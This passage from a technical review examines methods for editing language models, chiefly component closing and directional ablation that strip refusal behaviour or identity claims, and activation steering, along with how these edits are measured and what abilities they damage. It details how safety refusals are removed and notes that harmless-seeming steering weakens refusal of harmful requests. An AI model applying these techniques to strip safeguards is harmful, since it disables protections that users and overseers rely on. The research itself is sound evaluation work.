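The researchers then spread the same watermark over eight channels in each of three layers, and trained each group of channels to produce it both alone and with the others. The search closed 315 components, but only 7 of them were among the 24 implanted channels. The watermark training had never changed the other 308. Before the watermark disappeared, the answers changed from "YES" to "True" to "Exactly". Even after reopening, the model handled only six of the ten held-out tasks correctly, compared with all ten before the cut. L2W was precise when one small part of the model carried the behaviour, but much less precise when several parts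 could each produce it.

### Claims about identity

The natural targets were models' claims about their identity, when their knowledge ends, and how much text they can process at once. Jin and colleagues removed each claim from Qwen3.5-4B and from a larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which they tested with and without written reasoning before the answer. GLM's identity claim was false. On prompts designed to bring it out, the model consistently identified itself as Claude, or as Llama when reasoning was on.

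In all nine runs, the claim disappeared from both the target and the held-out prompts. The table shows some of these runs alongside the watermarks and two of the refusal runs discussed below. The last three columns give the number of capability prompts passed, out of ten.

| Target | Components closed | Still closed after reopening | Passed before | Passed after cutting | Passed after reopening |
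|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in one layer | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Watermark in three layers | 315 | 148 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen, identity | 115 | 38 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GLM, false identity | 23 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GLM, end of knowledge | 35 | 34 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| GLM with reasoning, text limit | 64 | 32 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Qwen, refusal | 140 | 56 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| GLM, refusal | 76 | 42 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

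Six of the nine edits caused no new failures on the capability prompts. Of the other three edited models, one recovered fully after reopening, and two ended up passing nine of ten prompts.

In these tests, "removed" means only that the judge no longer found the named claim, so a model that stopped calling itself Qwen but named another company's product would pass. The method can only remove claims and does not ensure that the replacement answer is true. The tests were also small, with two to ten target prompts and three held-out prompts for each claim.

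In the runs where GLM reasoned before answering, including a refusal run, Claude marked 97 distinct places with revealing words. Of these, 96 were in the reasoning and one was in the answer. A search that traced only the words of the final answer would have started too late in the response.

### Comparison with directional ablation

Jin and colleagues compared L2W with directional ablation on one further target, refusal to write adult fiction. After L2W, none of the three set-ups refused any target or held-out prompt. After directional ablation, Qwen still refused one of six target prompts and one of ten held-out prompts. GLM without reasoning answered all five target prompts but refused one of the ten held-out prompts, while GLM with reasoning refused none of either kind.

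Directional ablation left benchmark scores close to their original level, whereas Qwen scored 23 points lower on an instruction-following test after L2W. Qwen still passed all ten capability prompts that guided the reopening, so those prompts were too few or too easy to detect the loss.

The comparison does not show that closing components removes refusal more thoroughly than deleting a direction. The difference was one or two responses per model, and the direction came from only five or six refused prompts and as many answered ones, whereas Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each. Directional ablation was also applied only once, while L2W went through more than 50 rounds of testing and cutting on each model. The advantage could therefore come mostly from the repeated testing rather than the kind of cut. Jin and colleagues did not report whether the edited models still refused other kinds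 of request, so the edits may have removed legitimate refusals too.

### Keyword counts and judges

A search of this kind stops when its measure of the behaviour reaches zero, so it will stop too early if the measure misses some cases and keep cutting for no benefit if the measure raises false alarms. A human reviewer who checked 250 of the L2W judge's verdicts agreed with 249 of them. Many editing tools use a simpler measure, counting a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

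Keyword counts mistake some helpful responses for refusals and miss some real refusals, because whether a response is a refusal depends on the help it gives. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as compliance if it gives substantial help, even if it opens with an apology, and as a refusal if it doesn't, even if it opens with "Sure". If a user asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, a keyword count would label "I'm sorry to hear your knife is dull. Start with a coarse stone" a refusal, but would miss the refusal in "Sharpening is best left to a professional".

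Refusals are more likely to be missed after repeated cuts. As L2W closed more components in Qwen, the model's refusals changed from "cannot" to "unable", then to "do not generate", and finally to mentions of safety guidelines. A search that checked only for the early phrases would have stopped while the model was still refusing.

Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 responses by hand and used them to test automatic methods. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

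$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the method and the human labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The correction matters because about 70% of the responses were refusals. A program that called every response a refusal would agree with people 70% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

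Keyword matching had a kappa of 0.37. WildGuard, an open model trained to detect refusals and harmful content, reached 0.61, and small language models fine-tuned on 2,640 of the human labels reached about 0.81. If each method labelled responses as refusals as often as people did, these kappas would mean that the methods agreed with people on roughly 73%, 83% and 92% of responses.

A general-purpose model does not always make a good judge. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.79 without fine-tuning, but Llama 3 8B scored −0.51, worse than chance, when Xie and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. Llama often refused to judge material it classed as unsafe, and the researchers counted each refusal as a disagreement.

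Those figures come from models without an edited refusal direction, and editing seems to make keywords less reliable. In November 2026, Young compared keyword counts with WildGuard's labels on the same responses from 42 edited models. Using the first 100 tokens of each response, the two refusal rates differed by only 0.5 percentage points when averaged over all the models. But for a single model they differed by 7.0 points on average, with the keyword rate higher than WildGuard's for some models and lower for others. These errors largely cancelled in the overall average, but they would not cancel for someone who had edited just one model.

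When Young applied the keywords to the full responses, the keyword labels agreed with WildGuard's with a kappa of 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 for the edited models in the main study. One reason for the lower agreement is that a long, helpful answer often ends with a warning that contains one of the keywords. Without human labels, the comparison can't show which measure was right in each case. WildGuard and another judge model, Qwen3Guard, agreed with a kappa of 0.82, but two judges can make the same mistakes.

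### What the first token leaves out

Measures of damage can mislead a search too. First-token KL divergence, which researchers often use to screen out damaging edits, is quick to compute but covers only the start of the response. The divergence over a whole response is a sum over its tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_j \mathbb{E}_{y_{<j}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<j})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<j})\big)\Big],$$

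and first-token divergence is only the term with $j=1$. If that term is 0.01 and each of the next 200 tokens adds 0.02, the total is 4.01. An edited model could open its answer to a programming question exactly as before and still make mistakes in the code.

Young selected only edits with a first-token divergence of at most 0.1. Among 56 edited models, this divergence had almost no relation to the change in benchmark scores (rank correlation −0.03), and one edit within the limit lowered Gemma 4 31B's average score by 21 points. A small divergence therefore does not guarantee that a model has kept its abilities. Larger divergences may still be harmful, since none of the selected edits exceeded the limit. Cristofano reported a lower first-token divergence after cleaning the refusal direction, but that alone does not show that the model kept its abilities.

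A measure that covers the whole answer worked better. Young took the original models' answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated the average drop in log-probability per token when each edited model scored the same text. The largest drop was 0.279, meaning that the edited model typically gave each token about 76% of its original probability. The measure's rank correlation with the change in benchmark scores was −0.48, which makes it useful as a warning but too weak to replace tests of the abilities themselves.

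### Prompts that the search has not used

A search can overfit its test prompts even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a program tries 100 different edits, and each leaves the behaviour in place on 20% of all possible prompts. If the program tests each edit on ten prompts, an edit has a $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, chance of showing no failures. Around 11 of the 100 edits would therefore pass all ten tests by luck, and a search that picks the best score would choose one of them. On new prompts, that edit would still fail 20% of the time.

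A search can also miss parts of the model that its prompts never activate. If every target prompt is "Who are you?", L2W will close the components that produce the answer, but it may leave others that produce the same claim when a user asks the model for a short biography of itself.

Young ran each search on one set of prompts and tested the results on 972 others. The editing method that did best on the search prompts also did best on the new ones in only 7 of 12 comparisons. Of the new prompts, 44 matched or nearly matched a prompt in the dataset used for the search, so Young reported results with and without those 44. Some comparisons between older and newer models also depended on where the test prompts came from.

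Held-out testing measures one edited model, and another run of the same method may produce a model that scores differently. When Young repeated ten searches with a different random seed, the refusal rate on held-out prompts changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2.

A test with few held-out prompts can miss a high failure rate. If a model shows no failures on $n$ independent prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. This bound is 63% for the three held-out prompts in each identity test and 26% for the ten in the refusal tests. Getting it below 1% takes about 300 prompts.

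## The cost in knowledge and reasoning

An edit can remove a behaviour on every held-out prompt and still leave the model worse at answering questions or solving problems. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that weight orthogonalisation removes refusal "with minimal effect on other capabilities". Later studies support this for many edits, especially on multiple-choice tests, but in one case an edited model lost more than a quarter of its arithmetic score.

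### The 2024 measurements

The main evidence for the 2024 claim comes from four benchmarks: the MMLU exam, the TruthfulQA test of common misconceptions, the ARC multiple-choice test of grade-school science, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems that usually take several steps to solve. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed in the largest model of each family.

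| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, no score changed by more than 1.5 points, and seven of the fifteen scores rose. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models.

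The results vary more across all 13 models. Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU, more than chance would explain. TruthfulQA scores fell for every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Larger models lost less within each family, so a table of only the largest models shows the smallest loss in each. Arditi and colleagues also left out the chat template, following the practice of a public leaderboard, so they did not test the models in the format people normally use.

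The MMLU result has held up in newer models. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares deleting the refusal direction with deleting a random one in six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 MMLU questions. Deleting the refusal direction changed the scores of five models by 0.7 points or less. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. Deleting a random direction never changed a score by more than 0.6 points. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so it isn't surprising that a model can usually still answer correctly without one of them.

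### Why truthfulness scores fall

Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA scores fall because the questions are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. One question asks why the government lies about "the truth that UFOs are alien ships". The original Llama 3 8B replied that the government does not lie about this and that there is no conclusive evidence of alien ships. The edited model called it "the eternal question" and listed possible motives for a cover-up, including national security and fear of panic.

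The edited model's answer also included a caveat that there was no definitive proof, so the model had not lost the relevant fact. But the answer no longer rejected the question's premise. Rejecting a premise is a little like refusing, because either way the user doesn't get the answer they asked for, and the refusal direction may contribute to both. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing also lowers TruthfulQA scores, which suggests that the drop comes from losing refusal rather than from damage caused by deleting a direction.

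If this is right, much of the loss comes from a change in how the model tends to respond rather than in what it knows. One example can't establish that, and the benchmark score alone can't distinguish the two. Either way, someone who edits a model to fix over-refusal ends up with a model that is more likely to go along with a false claim.

### Arithmetic after different kinds of edit

The losses in arithmetic can be much larger. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested three models before and after removing refusal. Two of the edits were single-pass: the program computed the direction once and removed it with preset settings. The third was a search that tried 50 combinations of layers and strengths, and scored each by how often the model still refused and how far its first-token probabilities had moved. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each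 model solved.

| Model | Original | Single-pass edits | Search-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 43.6 and 44.4 | 40.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 47.6 and 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9 | 72.4 and 70.5 | 52.1 |

The single-pass edits lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 0.13 and 0.28 points, and the search-based edit lowered them by 7.81. Most of the 7.81-point average drop comes from Yi, whose changes ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81. The standard error of a score was about 1.3 points, so the gain could easily be chance, but the loss is far too large for that. The edited Yi model with the 18.81-point loss lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. First-token KL divergence didn't reveal the damage either, since it was higher for Mistral, which lost almost nothing.

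These averages don't show that single-pass edits are safer. Young reports the edited models' refusal rates for the search-based edits but not for the single-pass ones. The single-pass edits may have done less damage only because they removed less refusal. A fair comparison would require adjusting each edit until the models refused equally often, then measuring the damage.

Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle mathematics may overlap with those that represent refusal. However, the two single-pass edits of Yi also targeted refusal and caused no measurable loss in arithmetic. If there is an overlap, its effect must depend on which layers the edit changes, how strongly it changes them, or how much refusal it removes.

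Part of the reason may be that small errors affect GSM8K scores more than scores on a multiple-choice exam. To solve a word problem, a model has to write out a series of steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. Suppose every problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right independently. Yi's original score of 70.9% would then correspond to 93.4% accuracy per step, and its score after the search-based edit to 87.8%. A drop of under 6 points in accuracy per step would therefore lower the GSM8K score by almost 19 points.

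Young also scored GSM8K by strict matching, which requires the final answer to appear in a fixed format. An edit that changed how the model presents its answers would lower the score even if the arithmetic was still correct. Young doesn't report how much of Yi's loss came from wrong numbers rather than wrong formatting.

### A model that kept its arithmetic

In another study, arithmetic was almost the only ability that editing preserved. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, edited EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tuned for military use. Before editing, the model answered only 3% of 221 questions that US Army veterans had written as examples of what soldiers legitimately need to ask. The researchers ran a long search-based edit that produced a series of models, ranging from very mildly to very strongly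 edited.

The table shows four of these models and, for comparison, a Gemma 3 12B model that someone else edited using the same kind of search. KL divergence from the original model indicates how strong each edit was. The other figures are percentage changes from the original score, so a fall from 50 to 45 is −10%. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword a certain number of times.

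| Model | KL divergence | Military tasks | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B | 0.21 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +1.1 | +4.2 | −6.9 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 0.43 | −2.0 | −3.4 | +0.3 | +4.4 | −13.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 1.22 | −14.3 | −11.8 | +0.8 | +5.8 | −17.3 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 2.62 | −34.2 | −14.6 | −1.7 | +6.8 | −21.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.10 | not tested | −27.8 | −18.2 | −8.0 | −17.1 |

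As the edits got stronger, TruthfulQA scores fell early and kept falling, to 21.8% below their original level, while GSM8K scores did not drop by a statistically significant amount at any strength. Under strong edits, scores fell more on the military tasks, which test specialised knowledge in fields such as logistics and combat medicine, than on the general benchmarks. FitzGerald and colleagues read cases that the original model got right and a heavily edited one got wrong. The edited model's reasoning was as long as the original's but contained more mistakes, and they found no clear pattern in the mistakes.

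Several differences could explain why arithmetic suffered in Yi but not in EdgeRunner, and the most plausible is that the problems were easier for EdgeRunner. It comes from a family of models that reason at length before answering, and grade-school problems may be easy enough for such a model to solve even after some damage. The same edits lowered its scores on the harder questions in GPQA Diamond, which fits this explanation.

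*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports a similar result. After its researchers removed a refusal direction taken from the written reasoning of four models, the models generally did worse on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond and a set of hard reasoning puzzles. The individual AIME scores are rough because the competition has only 30 problems, so one extra mistake lowers the score by more than three percentage points.

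Yi, EdgeRunner and Gemma all went through a search-based edit, but only EdgeRunner kept its arithmetic, so the kind of edit doesn't explain the difference. The length of the search might matter, because FitzGerald and colleagues ran 10,000 trials and Young ran 50. But a longer search would mainly help find milder edits, and EdgeRunner kept its arithmetic even under the strongest ones. The two studies also used different software to score the answers. Neither study isolates any of these factors, so the explanation remains a guess.

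### Steering within a capability budget

An operator can balance the effect of activation steering against the damage it does by adjusting its strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how much steering four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could tolerate. It steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, both up and down in each model, for a total of 56 cases.

For each case, Raj first chose the layer where steering moved the behaviour most, and then looked for the strength that moved it furthest within a budget for lost ability. Let $\Delta A_k(\alpha)$ be the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$ at strength $\alpha$, and let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. A strength is within the budget $\varepsilon$ if

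$$\min_k L_k(\alpha)\ge-\varepsilon.$$

The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The maximum allowed drops in accuracy were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Raj then fixed the layer and strength of the edit and tested them on new questions.

With a budget of one point, the search found no usable strength in 32 of the 56 cases. In the other 24, steering almost always still changed the behaviour on the new questions, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the budget. With a budget of three points, 55 cases had a usable strength, and 40 of them (72.7%) passed both tests. Raising the budget to five points increased the number passing only slightly, to 43 of 56.

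The one-point result partly reflects how strict the test is. Suppose steering changes 8% of a model's answers to 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change still extends more than one point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that some failures may reflect this uncertainty rather than real damage.

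The budget also protected only the abilities it covered. At the settings chosen for the three-point budget, GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 cases individually showed a clear loss, but each used the same 64 problems, too few to show one in most cases. Steering also raised perplexity on encyclopaedia text by 6.63%, so the models typically gave each token about 94% of its original probability.

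A multiple-choice answer depends on very few steered tokens, whereas a worked solution may contain hundreds, each steered in the same way. Besides causing wrong answers, steering can keep a long response from ending. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 8B away from refusal, 7 of the model's 24 open-ended responses had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

The effect on sycophancy carried over to open-ended answers. A judge that did not know which responses came from a steered model rated sycophancy from 0 to 4. The average was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 when Raj steered against sycophancy and 2.77 when Raj steered towards it.

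### Strength, layer and base model

Stronger edits generally do more damage, and each further gain tends to bring a larger loss. In EdgeRunner, the edit with a KL divergence of 0.43 raised the share of the veterans' questions that the model answered from 3.0% to 69.5%, and lowered performance on the military tasks by 2.0%. Raising the share by another 23.6 points, to 93.1%, lowered performance by a further 12.3%. With the strongest edit, the share fell back to 82.7% and the losses kept growing.

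Comparing strengths between models requires a common scale, because the same added vector is a large change to a short activation and a small change to a long one. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer:

$$\eta=\frac{\lVert\alpha v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert}.$$

The strength of an edit, $\eta$, is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations, so a vector of length 10 added to activations of typical length 50 gives an $\eta$ of 0.2. Across the 56 cases, $\eta$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text, and 0.57 with how much worse it became at GSM8K. Strength therefore accounts for much of the damage to general language modelling, but less of the damage to arithmetic.

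Steering worked best at layers 11 to 16 of 32 in the two Llama models and Mistral, and at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Raj chose these layers for their effect on the behaviour and measured the lost abilities only afterwards, so a different layer might do much less damage while giving slightly less control. There is some reason to look for one, since steering one behaviour disturbed the other six most at about 42% of a model's depth, which is within the best range for every model except Qwen2.5.

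The evidence suggests that robustness to editing does not depend on the model alone. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 appears in both Young's and Raj's experiments. Its GSM8K score fell by less than a point under each of Young's three weight edits. Yet under Raj's three-point budget it had the lowest success rate of the four models, with 8 of 14 settings passing both tests, compared with 12 of 14 for Qwen2.5. The benchmark that came closest to exceeding the budget was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other models.

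How much ability a model loses from steering can depend on where its ordinary activations lie. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that steers a token only if its activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary, such as the one between honest and dishonest text. In Llama 3.3 70B, activations for neutral text also fell on the dishonest side, so the method steered answers that needed no correction, and MMLU accuracy dropped by 16 points. It largely preserved the model's abilities when steering towards compassion.

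That loss is unusually large for a test of knowledge. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, under several steering vectors and strengths, and the largest changes were typically below 5%.

Someone who only wants to reduce flattery or needless refusal can also put an instruction in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared activation steering with such an instruction on two models, measuring side effects on writing quality, task performance, safety and reliability. Any steering method that changed the target behaviour more than the instruction did also had greater side effects overall.

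## Unintended changes in other behaviour

Benchmark scores measure how often a model answers correctly, so an edit can leave them unchanged while altering how confident the model sounds, how much it explains and which answer it favours when the evidence is balanced. The most direct test of this for abliterated models used 21,600 predictions about Polish shares.

### Stock calls with nothing to refuse

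*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two chat models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, with versions whose weights another developer had edited to remove refusal. Playing the research director of a fund, each model read four analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate, then predicted whether a share would rise or fall. The briefs and transcripts were identical for every model. Each of the four models made 5,400 predictions, five for each of 60 companies in each of 18 weeks.

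Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models reflects their tendencies rather than their skill. The original models never refused in their 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Each model also had to give its confidence from 0 to 1 and write one sentence arguing against its decision. The table shows how the edited models differed from the originals.

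| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise, percentage points | +12.2 | +7.4 |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism, words | +4.0 | +7.4 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |

The 95% confidence interval excludes zero for every figure in the table. The market rose over the period, but both versions of each model received the same evidence, and the edited models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The optimism did not improve the models' forecasting skill. In the sample of large companies, the edited Gemma did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones.

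Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01, but the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Fafuła argues that if the edit had only removed a restraint on the models' answers, both models should have become more confident. Gemma's answers also remained consistent despite the increase in low-confidence predictions. For all four models, all five answers to the same question agreed in 91% to 95% of cases.

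Tests of instruction-following would have shown little of this. Every answer was in the required format, and Qwen followed the detailed instructions as well after the edit as before. Gemma followed them slightly less well. The share of its answers that named a specific price or level that would change its conclusion fell from 95% to 85%.

The optimism may not be specific to finance. When Zhao and colleagues added a refusal direction, the model tended to answer "No", so deleting such a direction might make a model favour whichever option sounds positive. Fafuła also raises the possibility of a general shift towards positivity, which a test on shares alone can't rule out.

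The study covers one task, in Polish, with one assigned role. One developer edited both models and has not fully published the procedure. The study also did not compare these edits with an edit along a random direction. The results therefore show that these edited models lean differently from their originals, but not that editing the refusal direction in particular caused the difference.

### Failed predictions and false results

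Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the main data, and only the prediction of more optimism held as written. Another was that the edited models would less often state a confidence of 0.45 or below. At most 0.2% of any model's answers were in that range, so this prediction could hardly be tested. Fafuła chose the 0.60 threshold after seeing the data, and at that threshold the edited Gemma gave low-confidence answers more often, contrary to the prediction.

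The remaining prediction was that the edited models would use fewer words that express doubt. The plan required a fixed list of these words before the run, but Fafuła made the list afterwards and therefore treats the result as exploratory. The result for Gemma depends on whether concessions count as doubt. If they do, the edited Gemma used more such words than the original (4.90 per 100 instead of 4.47), while the edited Qwen still used fewer.

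In an earlier pilot, the edit seemed to remove low confidence altogether. However, the original and edited models had been compressed with different quantisers, which are programs that store weights at lower precision to save memory. When Fafuła repeated the comparison with uncompressed weights, Gemma's low-confidence answers became more common after the edit.

The first full run of the edited Gemma was also faulty, because the model came with an older chat template that wrapped the instructions in programming brackets and replaced line breaks with symbols. Fafuła discovered this by checking how many tokens each model had received, then discarded the run and collected all 5,400 predictions again with the original template. Either fault could have been mistaken for an effect of the edit.

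### A matrix of side effects

Fafuła measured a few behaviours after one kind of edit. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours under activation steering in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They ranged from using analogies and showing empathy to making minimal changes to code and refusing requests. The researchers computed a steering vector for each behaviour as a difference in means from about 50 pairs of prompts. In each model, 47 to 52 of these vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change.

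The results form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The researchers computed the entry for steering behaviour $i$ and measuring behaviour $j$ as follows:

1. They found the range of steering strengths over which the model still wrote coherent text, and picked five evenly spaced strengths within it.
2. At each strength, the model wrote four responses to each of 96 prompts.
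3. A judge scored every response for behaviour $j$, usually on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores and took its slope $\hat\beta_{ijp}$.
5. They averaged the slopes over the prompts.

In symbols, if $s_{jp}$ is the score of a response written at strength $\alpha$ and $\bar\alpha$ is the average strength,

$$\hat\beta_{ijp}=\frac{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)\,s_{jp}}{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)^2},\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{1}{96}\sum_p\hat\beta_{ijp}.$$

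Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for one prompt are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6. The slope is 1.6/10, or 0.16. Multiplying by the width of the range, 4, gives a change of 0.64 points from one end to the other.

After correction for the number of tests, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, depending on the model. Steering one behaviour therefore changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its score for initiative (making suggestions the user hadn't asked for) by 1.09 points. In a small control, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so arbitrary changes to the activations would not produce these effects.

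The scores depend on the judge. A judge from a different model family ranked responses very similarly (rank correlation 0.93). But when a person rated 15 of the behaviours, their agreement with the judge met the researchers' preset standard on only four.

### Elaboration against terseness

One pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. Each steering vector has a number $a_i$ for how much it makes the model elaborate, and each measured behaviour has a number $b_j$ for how strongly it rises when the model elaborates. The pattern contributes $a_ib_j$ to the entry for that vector and behaviour. Vectors with a high $a_i$ make the model volunteer suggestions, give examples and build up explanations in stages, and give short, punchy answers less often. Vectors with a negative $a_i$ do the reverse.

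The pattern probably did not come from the judge giving similar scores to related behaviours, because in responses written without steering, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance. Response length does not fully explain it either, since a model of how steering changes length explained at most 19% of the variance in the matrix.

This pattern accounts for most of the large effects, but roughly half of the significant entries come mainly from something else. In the two Gemma models, changes in safety behaviours were mostly separate from the pattern. In Qwen, strictness about refusing was among the behaviours most closely tied to it, so a vector that seems only to make Qwen more talkative may also change what it refuses.

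### Why asymmetry defeats similarity checks

Measuring a full matrix took about 128,000 responses per model, so a check that needs fewer would be useful. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two steering vectors can't fully predict their side effects, because it has one value per pair, while the effect can depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

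Cosine similarity is symmetric, with $\cos(v_i,v_j)=\cos(v_j,v_i)$, so it gives the same prediction for both effects in such a pair and must get the sign of one of them wrong. Any other symmetric measure, such as the distance between the vectors, has the same problem.

Asymmetry is possible because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction used to detect it (the probe). Suppose the steering vectors are (1, 0) for behaviour A and (0, 1) for behaviour B, and the probes are (1, −0.5) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Steering towards A changes B by 0.5, the dot product of A's steering vector with B's probe. Steering towards B changes A by −0.5. Each vector still strengthens its own behaviour by 1. The cosine between the steering vectors is zero, so a reader who checked only the cosine would expect no interaction.

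Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of five variants reached 23%, but the best variant differed between models, and choosing one requires the matrix that the similarity check is meant to replace.

Asymmetry accounts for only part of this failure. When the two effects in a pair have opposite signs, a symmetric measure must get one of them wrong. These errors make up 9% to 13% of the effects in pairs where both effects are significant, so a symmetric measure could still get the other 87% to 91% right. Cosine does much worse than that, so many of its errors must have other causes.

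### Forecasting the side effects

Ong and colleagues' alternative treats the steered and measured behaviours differently. They fitted two things to between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses from each model. One is a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. The other is a matrix $W$ that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place, four or five layers earlier. The forecast is

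$$\hat M_{ij}=r_j^{\top}Wv_i.$$

The matrix maps the steering vector for behaviour $i$ forward through the model, and the probe measures how much of behaviour $j$ the result contains. Swapping $i$ and $j$ changes both the vector and the probe, so the predicted effect of steering $i$ on $j$ can differ in sign from that of steering $j$ on $i$.

The researchers took the 10% of effects that the forecast ranked as largest and checked whether each behaviour rose or fell as predicted. The forecast was right for 68%, 78% and 71% of these effects in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. But raw cosine was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the effects it ranked as largest, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

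The forecast had a clearer advantage in ranking the side effects of a new steering vector. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also works for behaviours that researchers can detect but have no vector to steer. The matrix of measured effects is reliable enough that a forecast could reach a correlation of 0.83 or more, so this one misses much of the variation in side effects. Researchers can use it to decide which behaviours to test first, but they still need to run the tests.

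The size of an effect depended mostly on which behaviour was measured. Some behaviours change under almost any steering, and a list of these behaviours was better than the forecast at identifying the largest side effects.

### Safety lost when steering towards harmless traits

Editing activations can unintentionally weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector to make models answer harmless requests more readily and another to make them write in JSON, a structured data format. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B. Both vectors also made all three models tested more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the data used to build them contained nothing harmful.

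The model's probabilities changed most in the first few tokens of the response, which usually determine whether a chat model refuses or answers. This may be why a formatting instruction affects safety, since opening with a curly bracket rules out the apology that typically begins a refusal.

Steering personality traits carries a similar risk. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that some combinations of traits made the model less safe. Steering towards carelessness raised that trait's score by 81 points, but steering towards an anti-social trait raised its score only from 7.7 to 12.6 out of 100, which suggests that safety training limits the effect for that trait.

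In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods for reducing over-refusal on four models. Like earlier studies, they checked the models' general abilities and refusal of plainly harmful requests. They also tested whether refusal survives jailbreaks (prompts written to get around it), a property they call robust specificity.

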